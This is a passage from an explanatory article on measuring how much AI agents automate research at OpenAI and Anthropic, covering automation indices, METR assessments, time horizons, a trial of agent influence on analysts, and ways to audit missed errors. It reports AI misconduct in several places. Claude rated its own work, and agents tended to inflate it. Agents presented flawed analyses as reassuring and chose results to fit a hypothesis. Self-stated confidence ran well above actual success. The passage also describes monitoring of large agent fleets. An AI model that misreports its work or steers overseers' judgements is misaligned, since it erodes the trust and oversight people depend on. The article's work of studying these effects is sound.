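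The answers were more mixed for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the November report. Infobae reports that researchers in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of data, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

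These accounts are evidence that an agent can contribute to an important idea, but they don't show how often this happens. Nobody reported how many of Codex's other suggestions were useless. If the researcher had to sort through 200 suggestions to find a good one, recognizing it was a large part of the work. The interviewees also chose which ideas to mention, and people who talk through a problem with an agent for hours may not remember who suggested what.

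The same researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". TechRadar also reports weaknesses in software quality and experiment planning, and says seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. One pretraining researcher thought they were still better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had "no confidence" that this would last, according to The Rundown AI.

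Researchers still use the agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, up 62% from September, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, compared with half a workday in May. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing power.

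The survey shows that researchers value the agents, although nobody actually had to make the trade they were asked about. The usage figures are weaker evidence, because an agent that tries a failing approach all night adds as much running time as one that succeeds. OpenAI's staff also don't pay list prices out of their own budgets, as an outside laboratory would, so the company's usage isn't a guide to what is worth paying for.

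### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude does, rather than how often Claude succeeds. The company introduced its R&D Automation Index on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people can oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

The index uses Epoch AI's ratings from 0 to 5, which Anthropic writes as AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's names for the two levels that matter most at present. AI "collaborates" at AL3, where a human directs it closely, and "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

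Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was either led by Claude or done in collaboration with it (AL3 or above), so collaboration made up at least 64%. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous (AL5).

The Rundown AI describes an Anthropic example in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. At AL5, Claude would also have noticed the problem itself and deployed the fix without asking.

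Anthropic calculated the index by examining Slack messages and other internal records, having tasks rated on the scale, and weighting each task by how long it takes a person. A 30-hour task therefore counts as much as 30 one-hour tasks, which prevents thousands of trivial jobs from dominating the result.

The 26% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%. If Claude does most of a task from a short prompt but an engineer corrects it halfway through, Anthropic could still count the work as led by Claude, because its definition includes supervision. OpenAI would not count it as an autonomous success. The index also doesn't measure the quality of the finished work. If Claude led a project like the two in the shadow evaluations and produced a paper that experts would reject, the hours would still count towards the total.

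#### Claude rating Claude

Claude itself gave some of the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods for such measurements.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, and most of Anthropic's work lies close to it. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and Claude rates one collaborative task in ten a level too high, a true share of 19% at AL4 or above will appear as 26%. Agents tend to make their own work look better than it is, which would push the ratings up.

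A constant error would explain the rise less easily. If Claude had also overrated one collaborative task in ten in February, and collaboration already made up half of the work, the index would have been at least 5% rather than under 1%. This reasoning fails if there was little collaboration in February, or if Anthropic rated the two months with different models. The records could also have changed, because when agents write more of the status reports, a rater reading them may see more evidence of what the agents did and less of what people decided.

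People could estimate the error in Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing those ratings. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor these metrics.

#### What supervision means with 30,000 agents

About 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint, which is too many for people to follow directly. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examines the work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

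These monitors check for dangerous behaviour rather than incorrect research. They do not block an agent that draws a wrong conclusion from a harmless experiment, so the researcher who asked for the experiment still has to find the mistake.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has also let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR had access to internal benchmark scores, staff surveys and records of computing power, and interviewed about 15 people. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation.

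The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, but says this is uncertain.

Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people rather than working fully autonomously. So an OpenAI agent that completes only 35% of long tasks alone may still save time on many of the others, for example by writing code that a researcher then corrects.

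The assessment is more independent than the companies' own reports, but it has serious limits. It wasn't a controlled experiment, and the benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR discloses this and adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, but readers can't judge those interpretations for themselves.

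The staff's own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR got this figure from interviews and informal Slack polls.

A twelvefold gain for individuals and a 1.9-fold gain in progress could both be right. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 52% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes about 1.9 times faster. But the staff may instead have overestimated their gains, and a poll can't be used to determine which explanation is correct. METR finds the self-reports hard to interpret. It had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February risk report. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall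 risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

OpenAI's benchmark scores show a smaller change. On the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, its models have improved at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI measures 14 points a year for the industry's best models since late 2024. The 17% difference is uncertain because the two versions use different benchmarks and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version. The autonomous success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, a much larger change than 17%, so a large increase in delegated work doesn't have to produce an equally large increase in the pace of progress.

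### What a time horizon measures

Before the companies published these rates, many people used METR's time horizons to judge how much work an agent could do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (May 2025) explains how METR puts very different tasks on a single scale. METR measures how long human experts take on each task, from a few seconds for a single step in software development to eight hours for a research engineering problem. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. METR later increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

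The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls it the more useful figure for deciding how much work to give an agent without review, and notes that it is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. For GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, METR's 50% horizon is 6 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon is 47 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures are about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

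The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. For the chance to be 80%, (t/H)ᵇ has to equal 1/4. With t = 47 minutes and H = 390 minutes, this gives b ≈ 0.66, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5.3-Codex |
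|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 47 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 68% |
| 4 hours | 58% |
| 6 hours 30 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 47% |

On this curve, a researcher who wants an agent to be right 19 times out of 20 can give it only tasks that would take a person up to about four minutes. The top row depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so the real limit could be several times longer or shorter, but still far below six and a half hours.

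Errors also accumulate when one task depends on another. If an agent does five tasks in a row, each with an independent 80% chance of success, and nobody checks the work in between, it completes all five about 33% of the time. At the 50% horizon, where each task has a 50% chance of success, that falls to about 3%.

A 50% horizon of six hours could mean that the model always succeeds at half of six-hour tasks and never at the others, or that it has an even chance on each. If it has an even chance on each, it can help to run a task again and keep the result that passes a good test. If it always fails at some tasks, more runs won't help with those, and the researcher needs to know which ones they are. The horizon doesn't show this.

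The horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, though people sometimes read it as the time an agent can work without supervision. An agent might finish a six-hour task in 20 minutes, or run for two days and fail. Second Thoughts objects to a bolder misreading, that the trend in horizons shows AI capable of replacing most workers is five years away.

METR mostly uses software tasks because they have clear success criteria and the agent can check its own work. Everyday research tasks often lack both, and success rates on them seem to be much lower. METR's curve for GPT-5.3-Codex predicts a success rate of 58% to 68% on tasks of two to four hours. In March, a month after that model's release, agents at OpenAI completed 23% of tasks of that length on their own. Some of the gap may come from differences in how METR and OpenAI define success and estimate human time. OpenAI's researchers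 also give agents work that depends on internal systems and unwritten knowledge. By October, with newer models, OpenAI's rate had risen to 46%, still below the curve's prediction for GPT-5.3-Codex.

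## How working with an agent changes the researcher's own judgement

A success rate depends on somebody deciding which work is acceptable, and that person has often just spent hours reading the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. A trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 tested this assumption. Earlier trials by METR tested the related assumption that people can tell how much time AI saves them.

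### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what caused a change. The practitioners used Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend it to all the cooperative's farms.

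Each analyst made four analytical decisions on the way, and each decision had two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes most of the options, and OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* gives the results for each decision:

| Decision | Options | Choices that matched the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
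| Weighting of the data | Two ways of weighting | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms to include | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

The third decision shows how two sound methods can give different estimates. Suppose yields rose from 100 to 112 on the enrolled farms and from 90 to 98 on the others. Difference-in-differences compares the changes, 12 and 8, and estimates the programme's effect as 4. A levels adjustment compares the final yields, 112 and 98, after correcting statistically for how the farms differed beforehand, and may give another figure.

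For each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. It could not misrepresent the data, and it had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts did not know anyone had assigned the agent a preference.

Overall, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% compared with 14%).

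Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. According to Mediafax, they switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them, so ordinary second thoughts explain little of the switching.

#### What the coin flip establishes

High agreement alone would prove little, because an analyst and an agent that had learned from the same textbooks might both prefer yield per hectare without influencing each other. But a coin flip decided which measure the agent favoured, regardless of anyone's training or experience. Even if all 50 analysts had preferred yield per hectare, the agent would have disagreed with them about half the time, and agreement would have been about 50%. The agreement above that level must therefore have come from what the agent said.

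The trial can't show how strong the influence is in everyday work. The researchers made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to make the effect measurable, and they studied one task, in one profession, with one model. They also compared an agent with the same agent arguing the other way, so the result doesn't show whether an equally insistent colleague would have had as much influence.

### The effect on the final recommendation

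A coin flip also decided which of two final recommendations the agent favoured, but here the agent's influence was weaker. Among analysts whose agent favoured extending the programme, 54% recommended extending it, compared with 36% of the others. If the two groups were equal in size, that is a difference of four or five people.

The main analysis estimates a difference of 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the expected direction about 7% of the time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that a simpler analysis, which did not adjust for the participants' characteristics, gave a p-value of 0.037. Both tests look for an effect in only one direction, which makes it easier to get a low p-value. The direct effect may be real, but 50 recommendations are too few to be confident about it.

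The agent may have had more influence on the recommendation through earlier decisions, such as how to measure productivity. By the time analysts made the recommendation, they had an estimate of how much the programme raised productivity and a threshold of 3–4% to compare it with. Suppose productivity rose 2% when measured as yield per hectare but 6% when measured as yield per operating cost. If an analyst accepts the agent's choice of measure, that choice determines the recommendation, even if the analyst applies the threshold without the agent's help.

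The data fit this explanation. Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme using only the agents' assigned preferences on the analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They had not registered this analysis in advance, and because the group was so small, the result may exaggerate how well the prediction would work for other analysts. Even when a supervisor reserves the final decision for people, the agents' preferences on the earlier decisions may largely determine it.

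The trial also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to make recommendations that their own estimates did not support. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this result is also uncertain (p = 0.110).

### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their explanations of those decisions were less informative. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

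Some overlap would occur anyway, because there are only so many good reasons to measure yield per hectare, but the near-copies are harder to explain as coincidence. Analysts were asked for a justification, not its source, so those who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily hiding anything.

After the task, 52% of survey respondents considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced their decisions about as much as it influenced analysts who gave it more of the credit. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest, so confidence didn't indicate the agent's influence either. A research team therefore can't find out how much an agent shaped an analysis by asking the analyst.

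### When following the agent is no error

None of this shows that the analysts did poor work. As TecnoAndroid points out, a person can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their independence. Experts don't start an analysis with a view on every detail, and often form their views as they work. An analyst with no strong opinion can reasonably accept a good case for yield per hectare, and would gain little from agonizing over a choice with no right answer. Those who switched may have heard an argument they hadn't considered.

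This defence works better for one analyst than for a whole field. Suppose 20 teams study the same question and would normally split evenly between two defensible methods. The spread of their results would show readers how much the answer depends on the method. If all 20 use an agent with the same preference and follow it 86% of the time, about 17 will use the same method. Their agreement will look like independent confirmation, although nobody has made a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues had a similar concern about safety assessments built on many papers with the same hidden assumption.

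The defence also requires both options to be sound, which nobody guarantees outside an experiment. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had agents repeat a difference-in-differences analysis that its analysts had already done. Modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%, which Nesta did not consider wrong in itself. But the human analysts had found that the data violated the method's core assumptions, and no agent run reached that conclusion. Some runs raised concerns, but most presented the results as reassuring. A researcher who deferred to the agents would have made an error.

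Bad advice can also make people more confident. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, with Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, with the option of saying they didn't know. The AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. TecnoAndroid reports that people who saw them admitted ignorance much less often, and that their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI while their confidence nearly doubled. Few people would keep using an assistant that was always wrong, so the fall in accuracy is a poor guide to normal use. The rise in confidence is more troubling, because a confident person has less reason to check.

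### The eleven who worked without an agent

Another 11 analysts did the farm task without an agent, and at first sight their results make a strong case for using one:

| | With the agent (50) | Without an agent (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Analysts who made serious errors of method | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |

Luck alone would produce such a large gap in errors less than once in a thousand times. But these 11 people had chosen to work without an agent, and they had less experience on average. Suppose that the agent makes no difference, and that beginners make a serious error half the time and experienced analysts one time in twenty. A group made up mostly of beginners would still do far worse than a group of experienced analysts.

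The real groups were probably less extreme than that, so the agent may well have prevented some errors. A plausible explanation is that the researchers had instructed it to argue for sound methods, so analysts who followed it avoided unsound ones. But we can't tell from this table whether there was a benefit or how large it was. To measure that, the researchers would have had to choose at random which analysts got an agent.

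Anthropic has started a trial of that kind, giving some researchers access to Claude Code. In May 2026 it published the opening survey, of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, and promised to release the experimental results later.

### METR's trials with developers

In a METR trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task and compared the working times.

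The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). But they thought AI was making them faster, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026).

METR (2025) worried that readers would take the result of its trial as proof that AI tools were useless in general. METR had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one or two hours. The trial covered experienced people working on their own projects with the tools of early 2025, and as of late 2026 its main figure is of historical interest.

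#### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these estimates, where a negative number means that AI saved time:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
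| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. Bowley objects to posts that presented the second trial as evidence of an 18% productivity gain, and METR itself calls its data an unreliable signal.

The main problem with METR's trial was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

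Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. Across all ten, AI reduces the work from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the gain from AI, because the missing tasks are the ones on which developers expected it to help most. It also thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but they rely partly on the developers' expectations, and in the first trial developers had been wrong about whether AI helped at all.

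Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't easily say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy.

### Felt and measured help

The analysts and the developers could describe what happened, but to judge the agent's effect they also needed to know what would have happened otherwise. A developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't see how long the task would have taken without AI, and an analyst who chose yield per hectare doesn't see what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way.

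The same applies to Schwartz's tenfold speed-up and to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported to METR. Those figures could be right, but METR's first trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. Nobody knows how large such errors are with current agents, because the follow-up could not reliably measure the time saved.

People who feel helped by AI may be right even when it doesn't make them faster, because a tool can save effort without saving time. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Walking is more tiring as well as slower. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed with AI. Task times don't measure effort or any of these differences, so teams that want to know whether an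 agent is useful should decide beforehand whether they mean time, effort or quality.

### Practices that follow, and what has been tested

According to Mediafax, the remedies proposed after the farm trial include asking for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its own, presenting the arguments for both options, and specifying which decisions people must make themselves. The trial measured the agent's influence but did not test these remedies.

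Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's preference changed the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, somewhat less than its 72-point effect on choices overall. This hints that taking a side early offers some protection, but the two figures measure slightly different things, and people who take a side early may simply be surer of themselves. Most of those who disagreed with the agent still switched to its choice. Writing down the analysis plan before opening a session will therefore probably not stop a researcher from changing her mind, but it will show that she did. If the plan uses yield per hectare and the report uses yield per operating cost, a colleague can ask why the measure changed.

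A written plan also limits the search for a striking result. In one test in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents received data on an employment programme and could freely compare outcomes, follow-up dates and groups of participants before choosing one compelling finding. If a programme has no effect and an agent makes 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When a plan specifies the main comparison in advance, researchers can more easily treat the other 19 with suspicion.

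Asking for the case against the chosen option would address the one-sided advice in the farm trial. It is probably better to ask in a separate session that doesn't contain the first argument, and the researcher shouldn't reveal which option she prefers, because models often give answers that fit what their supervisor wants. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that prompting Claude Code to select results that fitted a hypothesis raised the share of runs declaring support for it from 10% to 90%, though the estimates hardly changed. A model can also write a persuasive case for either side on request, so the researcher should use the two cases to find considerations she missed, not to decide which option is better.

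Running the analysis both ways depends less on persuasion. Four decisions with two options each give 16 versions of the farm analysis, and once the code exists, an agent can run them all with little extra work. If 15 of the 16 put the gain above the threshold, it hardly matters who chose the method. If only eight do, the report should say so. *Inference after coding agents* had its agents save each analysis as a program that could run again on other data, which makes this check easier. The check won't reveal an assumption that fails in every version, like the one the agents missed at Nesta.

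Researchers can also record whether a person or the agent first proposed each choice. The transcript already contains this information and is more reliable than a justification written afterwards. This record would let readers see the agent's influence, though it wouldn't reduce it.

The Rome experiments tested one remedy directly. Paying people for right answers and penalizing wrong ones barely reduced the effect of the bad suggestions, so simply telling experts to be careful may not achieve much either. The other practices could be tested in a trial like the original, in which half of the analysts would commit to a choice first, or hear both sides, to see whether the agent's preference still moved choices by 72 points.

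METR's method is a sound way to measure time savings, and a team can use it on a small scale. The members list their tasks before starting, flip a coin to decide whether they can use the agent on each one, and log the hours. They should restrict this to short tasks, so that working without the agent loses them an afternoon at most, and count the tasks that people kept off the list. The logged hours don't show whether members also let more mistakes through when they work with an agent, so the team has to measure how many errors its reviewers miss, as the next section explains.

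## How a team can measure where machine answers can be trusted

The number of wrong answers that a team's reviewers accept can decide whether delegation saves any time at all.

### When delegation pays

Suppose a task takes a researcher 180 minutes to do alone. If she delegates it, she spends 15 minutes on the brief and 30 on checking the output. If the output is wrong and she notices, she does the task herself. If it is wrong and she doesn't notice, somebody pays for the mistake later. The expected time is

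brief + check + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL]

where p is the success rate, m is the missed-error rate (the share of wrong outputs that pass the check), H is the researcher's own time, and L is the time that a missed error eventually costs.

In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. With p = 0.46 and a perfect check (m = 0), the expected time is 45 + 0.54 × 180, or about 142 minutes, which is 38 fewer than the 180 the researcher would need alone. If the check instead misses one wrong output in five (m = 0.2), and each missed error leads to 1,200 minutes of repeated analyses and corrected drafts, the expected time rises to 45 + 0.54 × (0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 1,200), or about 252 minutes, which is 72 more than working alone.

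Delegation breaks even when the expected time equals H. With a perfect check, it saves time if the agent's success rate is above 25%, but with the imperfect check, the rate has to be above about 65%. At a success rate of 46%, delegation saves time only if the check misses fewer than about 7% of the wrong outputs. A better check can therefore make a task worth delegating even if the model stays the same.

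A team can also use the formula to decide whether to check a result. Without a check, the expected time is brief + (1 − p)L. If L is 1,200 minutes, skipping the 30-minute check saves time only when the agent succeeds more than about 96% of the time. If nobody will build on the result and a mistake wastes ten minutes, skipping the check is sensible at almost any success rate.

This version assumes that the researcher never rejects a good output, that a failed attempt contains nothing she can reuse, and that her own work contains no errors. The last assumption favours working alone. If 5% of her own results contained an error that wasted 1,200 minutes, delegation would take 38 minutes longer than working alone, rather than 72 minutes longer.

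#### OpenAI's try-then-fix estimate

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Across 220 tasks, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and a reviewer needed 109 minutes to review a result. The calculation assumes that the professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough.

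Expert graders preferred GPT-5's work to a human professional's 39% of the time. If the professional reviews the model's work and redoes the other 61%, the expected time is about 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 for the repeated work, or 360 in total. That is 1.12 times faster than the 404 minutes the professional takes alone. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, and using it was slower than not using it. If the professional could keep having the model try again, GPT-5 made the work 1.39 times faster, but GPT-4o made it take more than twice as long as working alone, because every failed attempt needed another review.

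The estimate doesn't count errors that reviewers miss, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic. The omission matters because the saving is only 44 minutes per task. If reviewers accepted one in ten of the failures, and each took more than about 19 hours to put right, the saving would disappear. The estimate is too pessimistic in another respect, because graders most often called the losing outputs acceptable but weaker than the human version, and a professional wouldn't redo all of those. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the figures.

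### Counting the errors that get through

A team can get the times and the success rate from a log, but not m, because nobody noticed the missed errors, so the team has to look for them deliberately.

#### Random audits

In an audit, someone draws accepted outputs at random and checks them much more thoroughly than usual, for example by redoing the work. Suppose the audit covers 30 outputs and all are correct. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the audit shows only that the error rate is below about 9.5%.

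| Outputs audited, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a team checks a random sample of outputs and finds no errors, 3 divided by the number checked is roughly the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence. Showing an error rate below 1% would therefore take about 300 outputs, or 900 hours at three hours per output, so audits of this size suit short tasks such as checking labels and references.

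When an audit does find errors, the team can calculate m. Suppose the team delegates 100 tasks, rejects 43 outputs and accepts 57, and the audit finds errors in 19% of the accepted ones. The team caught 43 wrong outputs and missed about 11, so m is 11/54, or about 20%. The 252-minute example uses these same rates.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that errors occur independently, and that the auditor recognizes every error. Thirty tables produced by one script are closer to a single observation than to thirty. If the auditor catches half the errors, 30 apparently correct outputs rule out only error rates above 19%.

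#### Planted errors

Audits are slow when real errors are rare. A colleague can instead insert known errors into outputs before the reviewer sees them. If she finds 15 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 75%. If she also finds 6 real errors, the outputs probably contained about 6/0.75 = 8 real errors, so about 2 remain. Her miss rate on the planted errors, 25%, is also an estimate of m for outputs that contain one error each.

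Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who finds 15 of 20 could have a true rate from about 53% to 89%. With that uncertainty alone, between one and five real errors could remain undetected.

The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is often false. A wrong digit is easier to spot than the code 99999 in a column of wages. If the reviewer finds real errors only half as often as planted ones, there were 16 real errors and 10 remain. Teams should plant copies of errors that have fooled them before, such as a constant tuned to pass a test or a report of a check that never ran. The reviewer shouldn't know which outputs contain planted errors, or she may read those more carefully than usual. The colleague also needs a complete list of the planted errors so that all of them can be removed.

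With two reviewers, a team can estimate how many errors remain without planting any. Suppose the first reviewer finds eight errors, the second finds six, and four are on both lists. The second found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that the second reviewer's detection rate is 50% and that there are 12 errors in total. Together they have found ten, so about two remain. But if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which is a particular risk when they are language models, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

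### Using a second model as the checker

A second model is an inexpensive reviewer, but it is less useful the more often it repeats the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

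Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Adding models hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would count as only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

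In this test, the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which may have inflated the overlap. But questions with more definite answers give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of them at least one model was right. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

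A team can't simply copy these correlations into its own calculations, because the measured overlap depends on what researchers assume about question difficulty and on which models they include (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026).

As in Schwartz's project, a second model's objections can still be useful. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system for working on an open mathematical problem. A Gemini model approved three of twelve claimed solutions, but a GPT model rejected all three. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues more generally that agreement between independently trained models can be a good way to select answers, provided their errors differ enough.

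To find out whether two models make the same errors, a team can give both 100 tasks with known answers. Suppose each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about four tasks, and the second model could catch as many as 16 of the first one's errors. If both fail on 12, the second model will probably catch no more than eight, so m, the share of errors this check misses, is likely to be 60% or higher.

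### What a model's stated confidence is worth

A model can also estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. The estimates are calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% chance are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, calibration alone isn't enough. A model that succeeds at 46% of tasks and states 46% for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which outputs to check. To help with that decision, the estimates have to be higher for its successes than for its failures.

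Three studies measured both properties. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then estimate whether the finished code was correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model then tried the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question answering, and its figures below are for answers given with at least 90% confidence.

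| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Question answering | 98.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

All of the models were overconfident, but the tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend over time.

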